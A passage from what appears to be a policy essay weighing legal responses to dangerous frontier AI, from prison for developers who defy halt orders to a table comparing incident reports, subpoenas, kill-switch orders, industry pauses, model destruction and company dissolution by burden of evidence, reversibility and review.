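The sponsors compare the prison sentences with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits someone who sets out to build a machine that could overthrow humanity, but it fits less well for an engineer whose model turns out, after training, to match people on a broad range of tasks. Unlike someone who secretly builds a nuclear bomb, the engineer may not have known what she was building.

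Prison is much easier to defend for people who disobey a specific order. Suppose a regulator orders a company to halt, a court upholds the order, and the directors restart the machines in another building. They had fair notice and a chance to argue their case, and they could easily have avoided punishment. A court could convict them without deciding whether the model was superintelligent or would have killed anyone. Congress could keep severe penalties for this kind of defiance and drop them for developers who merely misjudged what they were building.

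The table compares the main measures, leaving out OpenAI's pause because nobody forced it on the company.

| Measure | What it infringes | Evidence it needs | Milder alternative | Can officials undo it? | Who can review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports under SB 53 | Confidentiality | General evidence that frontier models can be dangerous | Voluntary reports, which companies can withhold | Mostly, unless secrets leak | Courts, when the state seeks a penalty |
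| FTC subpoenas | Confidentiality and executives' time | Known incidents | Fewer, narrower questions | Mostly, unless secrets leak | The commission, then a court |
| The June 2026 directive | Freedom to trade and users' access | A credible warning for the first days, test results after that | Blocking the technique or removing distrusted users | Yes, except for lost time and business | Courts, but only after the models went offline |
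| A block under Anthropic's draft bill | Freedom to trade | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | Monitoring or a limited release | Yes, except for lost time and business | A court, in advance |
| An order under the AI Kill Switch Act | Freedom to trade and users' access | An incident that has already happened | Suspending one kind of use | Yes, except for lost time and business | Homeland Security within days, then an appeals court |
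| The Ban Act's pause | Freedom to trade and research across the industry | Strong evidence that advanced development in general is dangerous | Halting only the riskiest runs | Yes, except for lives lost to the delay | Congress and the courts |
| Destroying a model | Property | Strong evidence about that model and the risk of storing it | Guarded offline storage | No | A court, which should hear the case first |
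| Dissolving a company | Property, and the jobs of people who are not liable | Proof of serious wrongdoing throughout the company | New managers or a ban on large training runs | Hardly ever | A court, which should hear the case first |
| Prison | Personal liberty | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of a knowing violation | Fines or a court order to stop | No, because nobody can return the years | A criminal court |
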